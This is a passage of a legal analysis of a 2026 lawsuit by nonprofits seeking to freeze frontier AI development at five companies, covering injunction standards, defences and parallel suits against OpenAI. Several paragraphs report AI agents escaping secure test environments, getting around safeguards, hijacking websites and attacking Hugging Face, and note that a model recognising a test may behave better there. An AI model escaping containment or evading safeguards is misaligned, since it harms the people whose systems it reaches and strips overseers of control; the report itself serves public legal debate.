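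If a signature were enough to comply, a company could employ people to approve whatever the agents proposed. A reviewer who approved 500 changes in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. A workable rule would list the decisions a person must make, such as choosing the research question, starting a large training run and accepting a new training method. It would also require that person to have the time and knowledge to say no. The words "or direct" also cover an arrangement in which an AI system plans the research and employees carry it out.

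### Obeying the order and checking compliance

An injunction must be clear enough for the people it binds to know what they may not do, because a court can punish disobedience as contempt. But California courts do not require perfect precision. In *Acuna*, the case about gang members in San Jose, the Court of Appeal struck out a ban on "annoying" and "harassing" residents as too vague. The California Supreme Court restored it because the purpose of the order made the words clear enough.

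The nonprofits could use the same reasoning to argue that a company spending billions of dollars on a successor to its best model knows it is trying to build something more capable, whatever the philosophical difficulties. This argument is convincing for a large new training run, which is probably what the nonprofits most want to stop. It is much weaker for a cheaper model or a software update, and a court would resolve any real ambiguity in favor of a company accused of contempt.

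Courts can struggle to enforce even a fairly simple order. In 2021 a federal judge, applying the UCL in a case brought by the games company Epic, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other payment methods. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting purchases. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025, after long hearings and a fight over internal documents. Violations by AI companies could be harder to detect, because they train their models out of public view, while Apple's new rules were public.

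A judge would therefore need technical help. The companies could preserve their best systems from 12 November, and an outside examiner could run those systems and any new ones on the same tests. The examiner would have to keep the tests secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them. Records of computing use would reveal large training runs that a company had not declared. This would take a lot of work. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic alone, and its estimate of the speed-up still depended heavily on the method of analysis. An examiner could probably recognise a big improvement but would struggle to prove a small one.

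The penalties for violating an injunction are modest for companies of this size. Under section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code, public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a violation lasting a full year would cost up to about $2.2 million. The judge could also jail executives for contempt, usually for no more than five days per act. An order would work mainly because large companies are unwilling to defy a court openly.

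### The test for a preliminary injunction

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and compares the harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order with the harm the defendant would suffer under it. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Butt v. State of California* (1992), the stronger the plaintiff is on one factor, the less it needs to show on the other. But the judge can't grant the injunction, however great the harm, unless the plaintiff has some possibility of winning.

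Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, put a similar idea into a formula in 1986. In his formula, P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant it if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

California judges don't have to use this formula, but it illustrates what the nonprofits would need to show. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 10% chance of winning, a wrongful freeze would cost $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The right-hand side is then $45 billion, and the left-hand side is larger only if the freeze reduces the chance of a catastrophe during the case by more than 4.5 percentage points. The nonprofits would rightly object that $10 trillion is far too little for human extinction. But a large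 enough figure would justify stopping almost any technology that somebody feared, so a judge would probably insist on good evidence for the probability of a catastrophe.

California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a government body sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win. Private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits do not get this presumption. Waiting months to ask for interim protection could also hurt their case, because it would make the disaster they warn about look less urgent.

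If the nonprofits won a preliminary injunction, they would normally have to provide a bond, which guarantees compensation to the companies if the court later decides that the nonprofits were not entitled to the order. The judge sets the amount according to the defendants' probable losses, which for these five companies could be billions of dollars. If a bonding company charged 1% a year on $5 billion, the nonprofits would owe $50 million annually, and the bonding company would want security for the rest. A judge can waive the bond for a plaintiff who cannot obtain one, but must consider the effect on the defendants and would hesitate to leave them unprotected against a loss of that size. A permanent injunction needs no bond, which may be a reason for the nonprofits to wait for judgment.

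### The effect of freezing only five companies

The companies could lose a great deal even if they kept selling their existing products, because they have built data centres and hired researchers expecting models to keep improving. The public would go without the benefits of better systems, including stronger tools for defending computers.

The freeze would also treat the five companies differently, because each has its own baseline. Suppose the best systems of three companies score 70, 60 and 50 on the same test. The company at 50 could not build a system that scored 55, although a rival was already selling one that scored 70. If the rival's system is safe enough to stay on the market, it is hard to see why the weaker one is too dangerous to build. A common limit of 70 would remove this inconsistency, but the other two companies could then catch up, leaving three developers at the highest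 level instead of one.

The nonprofits could defend separate baselines by arguing that each company has to control its own systems and that a company with a weaker model may also have weaker safeguards. But separate baselines would let the company that was ahead on 12 November keep its lead over the other four for as long as the order lasted, which is a strange result under a law against unfair competition.

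The injunction would not limit developers outside the suit, which include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba and American ones such as Microsoft and Amazon. If the best of them were six months behind and kept up its pace, it would reach the November level in six months and then move the frontier forward itself. If it had been relying on the leaders' published methods or the output of their models, it would slow down once the leaders stopped, and the freeze would delay progress for longer, though nobody knows how much longer. Researchers at the five companies could also resign and join a developer that was free to continue.

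The companies would emphasize this. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China. When Florida asked for an order against OpenAI alone, company spokesman Drew Pusateri called for policies that cover the entire industry, "not just one company".

By suing five companies together, the nonprofits have partly answered Pusateri. EconoTimes reported that the nonprofits argue competition pushes the companies towards more capable AI. Each company can currently say that the others would continue if it stopped, and an order against all five would remove much of that excuse. The order would still fall short of the international pause that Anthropic has said it would support. But the companies cannot easily arrange even a domestic pause themselves. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,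 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a separate suit already accuses four of them of unlawfully agreeing to slow down. Obeying a court order would carry much less legal risk than making a private pact.

The objection that China would continue development is harder to answer. Courts do not normally excuse an unlawful practice because foreign competitors do the same thing, but a judge who found that the companies had broken the law could still refuse an order that moved the danger abroad without reducing it. The nonprofits would do better to argue that a freeze would give safety researchers and governments more time. If it held back the frontier by even a year, researchers could spend that year working on systems they already knew, and governments could spend it negotiating, though its value would depend on how well they used it. Irreplaceable Education Fund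 et al. describe today's frontier systems as "the least capable they will ever be", and if the risks do rise with capability, an early stop would be safer than a late one.

### Narrower orders

A judge should prefer a narrower order if they think it would be enough to prevent the unlawful or unfair practice. Hetzscholdt took this view, finding the evidence of safety problems substantial but the freeze much harder to justify. He favoured independent audits and stricter controls on agents.

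Outside audits have the most political support. Illinois legislators have passed SB 315, which would require third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The law firm Faegre Drinker called this the first such requirement in the country and reported that Governor JB Pritzker planned to sign the bill. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to check frontier developers' work. An August 2026 essay in Fortune supported the proposal by pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault is ready to fly.

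The companies have already accepted the principle of outside audits. EconoTimes reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, asked for outside safety checks but set no mandatory timetable or sanction. On 3 December the White House announced that Nvidia and the five companies in this case had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A judge could make that promise binding on the five. They would find it hard to call such an order unworkable, but the nonprofits would say it doesn't address the main problem. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan, but cannot supply a method of control that nobody has invented.

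A stop until the companies meet set conditions would go further. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident wrote that he had asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company demonstrated safety measures it had itself called for. Florida and a group of eight other states have also asked courts for conditional limits on OpenAI. The company has shown that such a stop is possible. After Florida's request, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place.

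The conditions would have to be specific, because an order lasting "until the system is safe" would leave the parties arguing over what "safe" means. A judge could instead require working monitors on every test, a person able to stop any run, and evidence that escapes are rare. If a company runs a model n times and sees no escape, it can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 runs without an escape. A large developer could manage that, but the result would hold only for that model under those conditions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The company would also have to build the model before testing it, so the order would have to allow training inside strict containment, which the freeze would forbid.

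The research ban is narrower than the freeze. Companies could still release better products, so they would lose less. The judge also would not have to decide whether a model that was cheaper or better at math was "more capable". But the ban would do little about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because people can build a more dangerous model without handing the research over to AI.

A judge who wanted to go beyond the research ban could forbid training runs above a fixed size until an outside auditor confirmed that a company had met a published list of safeguards. The companies would know when they were breaking such an order and how to end it. The nonprofits might still object that no list of safeguards is good enough, and a judge could not be sure from the present evidence that they were wrong.

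## Defences, procedure and the state of the case

The case has barely started. Claims Journal reported that on the day the nonprofits sued, a Meta spokesperson declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Published accounts up to 5 December 2026 do not mention a case number, a judge's name, a removal, a demurrer or a hearing. By then, no company had said publicly how it would defend itself. Apart from the disputes over standing and SB 53, the defendants could argue that a court should leave the matter to legislators, that federal policy overrides a state court's order, that the freeze would violate free speech, or that the suit punishes them for what their executives said.

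### From delivery of the complaint to trial

The companies' silence means little, because their first deadlines had not passed. Those deadlines run from the day each company receives the complaint, which the nonprofits have until 11 January 2027 to deliver.

| Step | Time limit | If delivered on 12 November | If delivered on 11 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal to federal court | 30 days | 14 December | 10 February |
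| Answer or demurrer | 30 days | 14 December | 10 February |
| Motion to strike claims based on protected speech | 60 days | 11 January | 12 March |

The nonprofits can agree to give the companies more time to answer, but the companies cannot count on extra time to remove the case.

**Removal.** A defendant can move the case from state to federal court by filing a notice, and the move takes effect at once. All the defendants who have received the complaint must normally agree. The plaintiffs can then ask the federal judge to send the case back, and the companies would have to show a ground for federal jurisdiction.

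The usual grounds for moving a case from state to federal court fit this one badly. Defendants can remove a dispute between citizens of different states, but generally not if any defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and at least four of the five companies have their headquarters in California. Defendants can also remove claims that arise under federal law, but the nonprofits sued under a California statute, and a defence based on federal law does not make their claim federal. A company that builds models for the military could say that it acted under a federal officer's direction, but that would be hard to argue for products it develops for everyone else.

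Anthropic tried to remove another San Francisco case to federal court, but failed after nearly nine months. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit had sued the company over automated copying of its users' posts, bringing five state-law claims, including one under the UCL. Anthropic removed the case in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright, which is federal law. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court at the end of March 2026, noting that federal courts must refuse a removed case if there is any doubt about the right to remove it.

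Removing the case to federal court could help the companies even if the judge later sent it back, because they could keep releasing models while the judge decided. Each release would make a freeze dated 12 November harder to carry out.

In state court, the companies would probably file demurrers. If the judge upheld one, the nonprofits would normally get a chance to rewrite the complaint.

OpenAI has successfully used the federal equivalent of this defence, lack of standing, against the Hawaii resident who wanted its products kept out of his state. He made five claims, including public nuisance, and argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The court ruled that he lacked standing but let him rewrite four of the claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. The nonprofits are better placed, because they claim an actual loss of staff time, which California accepts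 as a basis for standing.

**Evidence gathering.** If the claim survives, each side can demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. The nonprofits would presumably want to question Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg. Since a 1992 ruling involving the insurer Liberty Mutual, California courts have protected the heads of large companies from such questioning unless they have unique or superior personal knowledge. Amodei would have difficulty using this protection to avoid questions about how he arrived at 25%, because they concern his own reasoning.

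**Trial.** A judge would hear the case without a jury. California gives plaintiffs five years to bring a case to trial.

In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a defendant to do something, but not one that forbids something. The freeze would mostly forbid conduct, so it would stay in force during an appeal unless a court suspended it. If the judge also ordered the companies to withdraw models already on sale, an appeal would probably suspend that part of the order.

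### What lawyers and commentators expected

The lawyers in Law360's September article were sceptical of suits to stop an AI catastrophe in advance. One reason, according to *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer, is that American courts are much readier to stop people from repeating conduct that has already killed than to speculate about what might kill. With a new technology, the parties can argue endlessly about whether anyone is repeating the earlier conduct. The essay still argues that a suit could succeed if the facts about AI's dangers were widely known, and it compares developers' practices to building a bridge with poor materials. The comparison is of limited help to the nonprofits. A judge could order a bridge builder to use better steel because engineers know what a sound bridge requires, but nobody has an equivalent standard for a frontier model.

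Hetzscholdt found the freeze hard to justify and questioned whether the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. A judge who shared that doubt could deny the freeze on that ground without deciding how dangerous AI is.

### Abstention

The companies could argue that the judge should abstain because the case calls for complex economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health insurer had paid a doctors' organisation a fixed sum per patient and left the organisation to pay the hospitals. The organisation went bankrupt owing money to a public hospital district, which argued that the insurer had unfairly shifted its financial risk to a weak intermediary.

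The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case on demurrer. Deciding what was unfair would have required judges to work out how the health-care industry should divide financial risk and who should supervise the arrangement, which the court considered a job for legislators.

In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), the plaintiff accused nursing homes of giving patients fewer hours of care than state law required. The appeal court also approved abstention, partly because an injunction would have required a judge to monitor staffing levels, which was the state health department's job.

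The companies could cite both cases, because a judge who ordered the freeze would first have to weigh its costs and benefits for the whole country and then supervise the testing of five companies' models, possibly for years.

The nonprofits have a good answer to *Alvarado*. The nursing homes in that case had a regulator that could enforce the staffing rule, but no agency can refuse permission for a new frontier model, so a judge who abstained would have no regulator to defer to. The nonprofits could also cite *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), in which a health plan had refused to cover certain therapies for autistic children. The appeal court declined to abstain because it only had to interpret a statute, which is ordinary work for a court.

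Courts have long handled public nuisance cases routinely too, but these require more judgement than the insurance statute in *Arce*. A judge who thought that legislators should set the pace of AI development could still decide whether running agents without adequate containment is a nuisance, so abstention is a greater threat to the freeze than to the lawsuit as a whole. Because abstention is discretionary, an appeal court would hesitate to overturn the judge's choice either way.

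### Federal policy and national security

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including orders from state judges. The companies would have to identify a federal law that conflicts with a freeze. ABC News noted that Congress had not regulated the technology when the nonprofits sued. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

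In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an order to federal officials does not itself override state law. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners on death row, and the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an even weaker basis for overriding a state court, because it is voluntary.

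**Foreign affairs.** The companies could get more help from *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with the president's approach to settling such claims, set out in an agreement with Germany.

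The companies could argue that halting five leading American developers would interfere in the same way with the president's policy of staying ahead of China. The nonprofits would answer that wanting to win a technological competition is not an agreement with another country. They could also cite a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, said that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough to override a state law.

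Some of the companies have a narrower defence based on national security. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor that follows precise government specifications can escape liability under state law for the design of military equipment. This defence might protect a model built to the Pentagon's specifications, but it would not protect the next public version of Gemini. A judge could exempt the work done to those specifications from the freeze.

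The federal government could also tell the judge that a freeze would harm national security. Even without a federal law to enforce, it might persuade the judge to refuse the freeze, because the judge must consider the public interest before granting an injunction. Congress could settle the question at any time by passing a statute that expressly overrides such orders.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits court orders as well as legislation. The companies could argue that a model is a form of expression, or at least a means of producing it. On that view, the freeze would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it occurs, which American courts very rarely allow.

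Courts have only partly accepted that software is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported that a federal judge in California had told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

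The nuisance case *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) also helps the nonprofits. New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that closing it would not violate the First Amendment, because the law applied to any building used for prostitution, whether or not it sold books.

An order to keep agents out of other people's computers resembles the order against the bookshop. The freeze is harder to defend by this comparison because it targets a model's general ability, and the ability that lets a model find a flaw in a server also helps it write and explain things. Banning large training runs would raise a weaker speech objection than banning the publication of research about them, so a judge who ordered a freeze would be wise to leave researchers free to publish.

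### SpaceX's challenge to AB 2013

SpaceX's AI business has already challenged a California AI law on free speech grounds. The law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they use to train generative AI systems. The company, then called xAI, sued on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI argued that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

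xAI also accused California of viewpoint discrimination because the state lets developers keep training data secret for security or military models but not for creative-writing models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought an argument based on these exemptions appeared weak. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries instead of suing, and he expected California to enforce AB 2013 through the UCL, the statute the nonprofits are using.

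In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. MLex (2026) reported that he found "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win its free speech claim. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Much of the appeal is about how closely judges should examine a law of this kind. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three standards. The company wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Bernal had used an intermediate standard, under which the state needs a valid interest in disclosure. California wants the more lenient rational basis test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the three legal organisations representing the nonprofits, filed a brief on California's side. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, expected the judges to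 lean towards the state. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, argued in another brief that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The appeal can guide the judge in San Francisco only loosely. AB 2013 requires companies to publish information, while the freeze would stop them from building models. A court could give companies strong protection against forced disclosure without deciding that training a model is speech. Ninth Circuit rulings on the Constitution also do not bind California's state courts, though state judges take them seriously. All five defendants could still cite a broad victory for SpaceX's business.

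The company came closer to the argument it would need against a freeze when it sued Colorado in April. xAI (2026) alleged that the state's law on algorithmic discrimination "severely burdens the development and use of AI" and stops developers from producing speech the state dislikes. The nonprofits could fairly easily distinguish their request from that law, because the freeze would apply regardless of the opinions a model expressed.

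### The anti-SLAPP law

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit that punishes someone for speaking out. California's 1992 anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask the judge to strike a claim that arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least minimal merit. The motion usually halts evidence gathering, and a defendant who loses it can normally appeal at once. That could delay the case for a year or more.

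The companies may want to file such a motion because the complaint includes so many of their executives' statements, but *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017) would make it hard to win. Sungho Park, an assistant professor at a California state university, alleged that it had refused him tenure because of his national origin. The university argued that his claim arose from what people had said while evaluating him. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a claim arises from speech only if the speech is itself the alleged wrong. The wrong Park alleged was the refusal of tenure. Likewise, the nonprofits are suing Anthropic for building its models, and they cite Amodei's 25% figure only as evidence.

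The companies could instead argue that building a model is itself protected expression, but they would first have to win the free speech argument. The same would be true if they objected to the use of their calls for regulation. Calling for a law is protected activity, but the nonprofits are not asking the judge to stop anyone from doing it.

The nonprofits may not need to answer the motion on its merits, because in 2003 California exempted certain public-interest suits from such motions. To qualify, the plaintiff must seek nothing for itself beyond what the public would get. The suit must enforce an important public right and bring a significant benefit to many people. Private enforcement must also be necessary and must cost the plaintiff more than its own stake would justify. The four nonprofits appear to fit these conditions well, since they have lost some staff time and want only an injunction.

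The companies would point out that the exemption covers only suits brought "solely" in the public interest. The California Supreme Court read that word strictly in *Club Members for an Honest Election v. Sierra Club* (2008), where the plaintiffs had also asked for relief that would help their own side in the club's elections. The companies could argue that the nonprofits cannot claim a loss of their own to get standing and then deny having any interest of their own. But the exemption depends on the relief a plaintiff wants, not on the injury that gives it standing, and the four groups would get nothing from a freeze beyond what everyone else would get.

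The exemption has an exception for suits over the creation of literary, political or artistic works. The companies could argue that their models fall under this exception, but that seems strained when the alleged harm is hacking. If the judge rejected the motion because the exemption applied, the companies would also lose their right to an immediate appeal, and therefore most of the delay that makes the motion attractive.

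## Other lawsuits over the pace of AI development

A Hawaii resident asked a judge to hold back an AI company in 2025, before the nonprofits did. In 2026, Florida and eight other states asked for limits on what OpenAI may develop. Four subscribers, by contrast, sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

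| Suit | Plaintiff | Main law | Effect on AI development if the plaintiff wins | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunt v. OpenAI*, May 2025 | A Hawaii resident | Public nuisance, product liability, negligence | No OpenAI products in Hawaii until safety measures are in place | Dismissed in September 2025, with permission to amend |
| *Florida v. OpenAI*, June 2026 | Florida's attorney general | Florida's consumer protection law, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards | Motion pending on 13 November 2026 |
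| Eight state suits, 14 October 2026 | Eight attorneys general | State consumer protection laws | No self-improving OpenAI models unless they are aligned with human values | No reported ruling |
| Subscribers' suit, 18 September 2026 | Four paying users | Federal antitrust law | No agreement among four companies to slow down | No reported ruling |

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued in federal court and represented himself. He also requested an emergency order to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii while the case was pending. That request lapsed when he rewrote his complaint two weeks later, and he did not refile it, so the court never considered it.

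Judge Jill Otake found in her dismissal order, which Midpage reprints, that Hunt had met neither the injury nor the remedy requirement for standing in federal court. He had alleged that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake italicised such words and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The harms he described were also not particular to him, because they would fall on everyone in Hawaii.

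Hunt replied that Hawaii's Supreme Court gives standing to people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue. Otake answered that anyone who sues in federal court has to meet the stricter federal test. All five of Hunt's claims came from state law, so he could have sued in state court, as the nonprofits have done.

On the remedy, Otake accepted OpenAI's argument that its competitors could keep offering comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how much regulation would reduce global warming. Otake considered that case different because Congress had authorised such challenges. The nonprofits are suing five companies, which weakens the objection about competitors but does not remove it.

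Otake did not rule that Hunt's fears were unfounded, and noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. OpenAI had also argued that the dispute was a political question, which federal courts leave to the other branches of government, but she declined to rule on that argument. She quoted a 2024 ruling from northern California against other plaintiffs who had sued OpenAI over AI's risks to humanity, in which the judge told them "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

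Hunt had until 8 October 2025 to file a new version of four of his claims. The later history of the case is unclear.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's case began as a consumer protection suit about ChatGPT. In the complaint, filed on 1 June 2026 in rural Highlands County, the Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses OpenAI of promoting the chatbot as safe while it helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it. The state is suing five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. It relies on public nuisance law and the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which resembles California's UCL. The complaint disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

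Florida's second argument concerns the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Most of his other requests concern the existing product, ChatGPT. They would keep minors in Florida off it, restrict its use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

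Uthmeier used the industry's own calls for a slowdown to support his request. His office wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and in a video he invited Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down. The nonprofits also used executives' warnings, but Uthmeier went further by treating OpenAI as having consented to the remedy. However, Altman had welcomed federal safety requirements that would be consistent across companies, and an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to overtake it.

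Florida also relied on a report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The nonprofits name no source for their figure of "thousands", but they may have used the same report. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) explains that the incidents include agents getting around safeguards, setting up message boards, prompting themselves and hijacking websites. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. If the nonprofits did use this report, it supports their number but not the impression that there were thousands of cyberattacks.

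Two days before Florida filed its motion, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. This escape came after OpenAI published its plan for stricter controls in August, so it is better evidence for the nonprofits than the July attack, which OpenAI could blame on safeguards it had not switched on.

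The pause covered OpenAI's most capable models. Before resuming, the company wanted additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning changes that bring an AI system's goals and behaviour closer to what people intend. In the published statements, it did not say which improvements would be enough or who would check them. Later model releases do not show that the pause has ended, because a company can release a model it trained earlier.

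OpenAI's pause could help either side. OpenAI can argue that a court order is unnecessary because it has already paused. Florida can reply that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause, and courts often grant injunctions against conduct that a defendant has stopped but could easily restart. Anthropic could face the same reply in San Francisco if it relied on its decision to delay training.

Florida's request is easier to defend than the freeze in one respect, because OpenAI could keep building better models if it accepted outside safeguards. But it has a geographical problem that the nonprofits mostly avoid by suing in the state where most of the defendants are based. In its June complaint, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", but its September request concerns model development, which a San Francisco company presumably does mostly elsewhere. OpenAI would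 surely object that Florida cannot regulate research in California.

Claims Journal reported on 13 November that Florida's motion, filed more than six weeks earlier, was still pending. A Florida ruling would not bind the San Francisco court, but it could be the first decision on whether a judge may require outside oversight as a condition of developing new AI models.

### The eight state suits

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

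Most of the allegations resemble those in Florida's original complaint. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded promises of safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also allege that it made ChatGPT flattering and human-like so that users would depend on it. The escaped agents are a smaller part of the case, though Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

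The request about the pace of development concerns self-improving AI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that only some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models "unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated". Claims Journal attributes the request to the states' lawsuits generally and writes that OpenAI would have to "ensure" that the models were aligned.

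The difference between "demonstrate" and "ensure" could matter a great deal. OpenAI might demonstrate alignment by passing an outside evaluator's tests, if the judge specified which tests counted. To ensure it, the company would have to guarantee how a model would behave in untested situations, which would make the condition an indefinite ban in effect. Either version would need a definition of "human values", and people in the eight states disagree about what those are.

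The nonprofits' proposed research ban is similar to the states' but has no reported exception for aligned systems. The states' version is therefore less drastic, at least as written, and applies to one company instead of five.

The states may struggle to connect a ban on self-improving models to the wrong they allege. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the obvious remedy is to make the company tell the truth and protect children. The ban follows more naturally from Iowa's claim about testing, which concerns what OpenAI does inside its laboratory.

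OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system could be perfect. It now faces similar claims in nine state courts, including Florida's, which could rule differently. A company can offer a different version of a chatbot in each state, but it cannot easily train a model under nine sets of rules. If one judge accepted an auditor's certificate and another did not, OpenAI would have to follow the stricter order or argue that the order should apply only in that state.

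### The pledge to "pace the frontier"

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wanted governments and companies to have that option because competition pressured each company not to slow down alone, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

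Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
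3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A company would take enough time to make its models safe, and the outside evaluators would confirm that it had.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly. Calling these exchanges a pledge would overstate them, since nothing suggests that the companies signed a common text or set a speed. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the industry's proposals depend on companies cooperating and, to some extent, on government regulation.

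### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paid subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. Meta, which the nonprofits sued, is not a defendant in this case.

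Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would give customers less for their money. They do not object to regulation, or to companies asking the government for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. His clients are suing over who sets the pace of AI development, and a victory would not force any company to go faster.

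The subscribers first have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough, because each may have reached the same decision separately. But an agreement need not be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The court inferred a conspiracy from the way they complied. The subscribers can describe Amodei's essay as a similar invitation and the public replies as acceptances.

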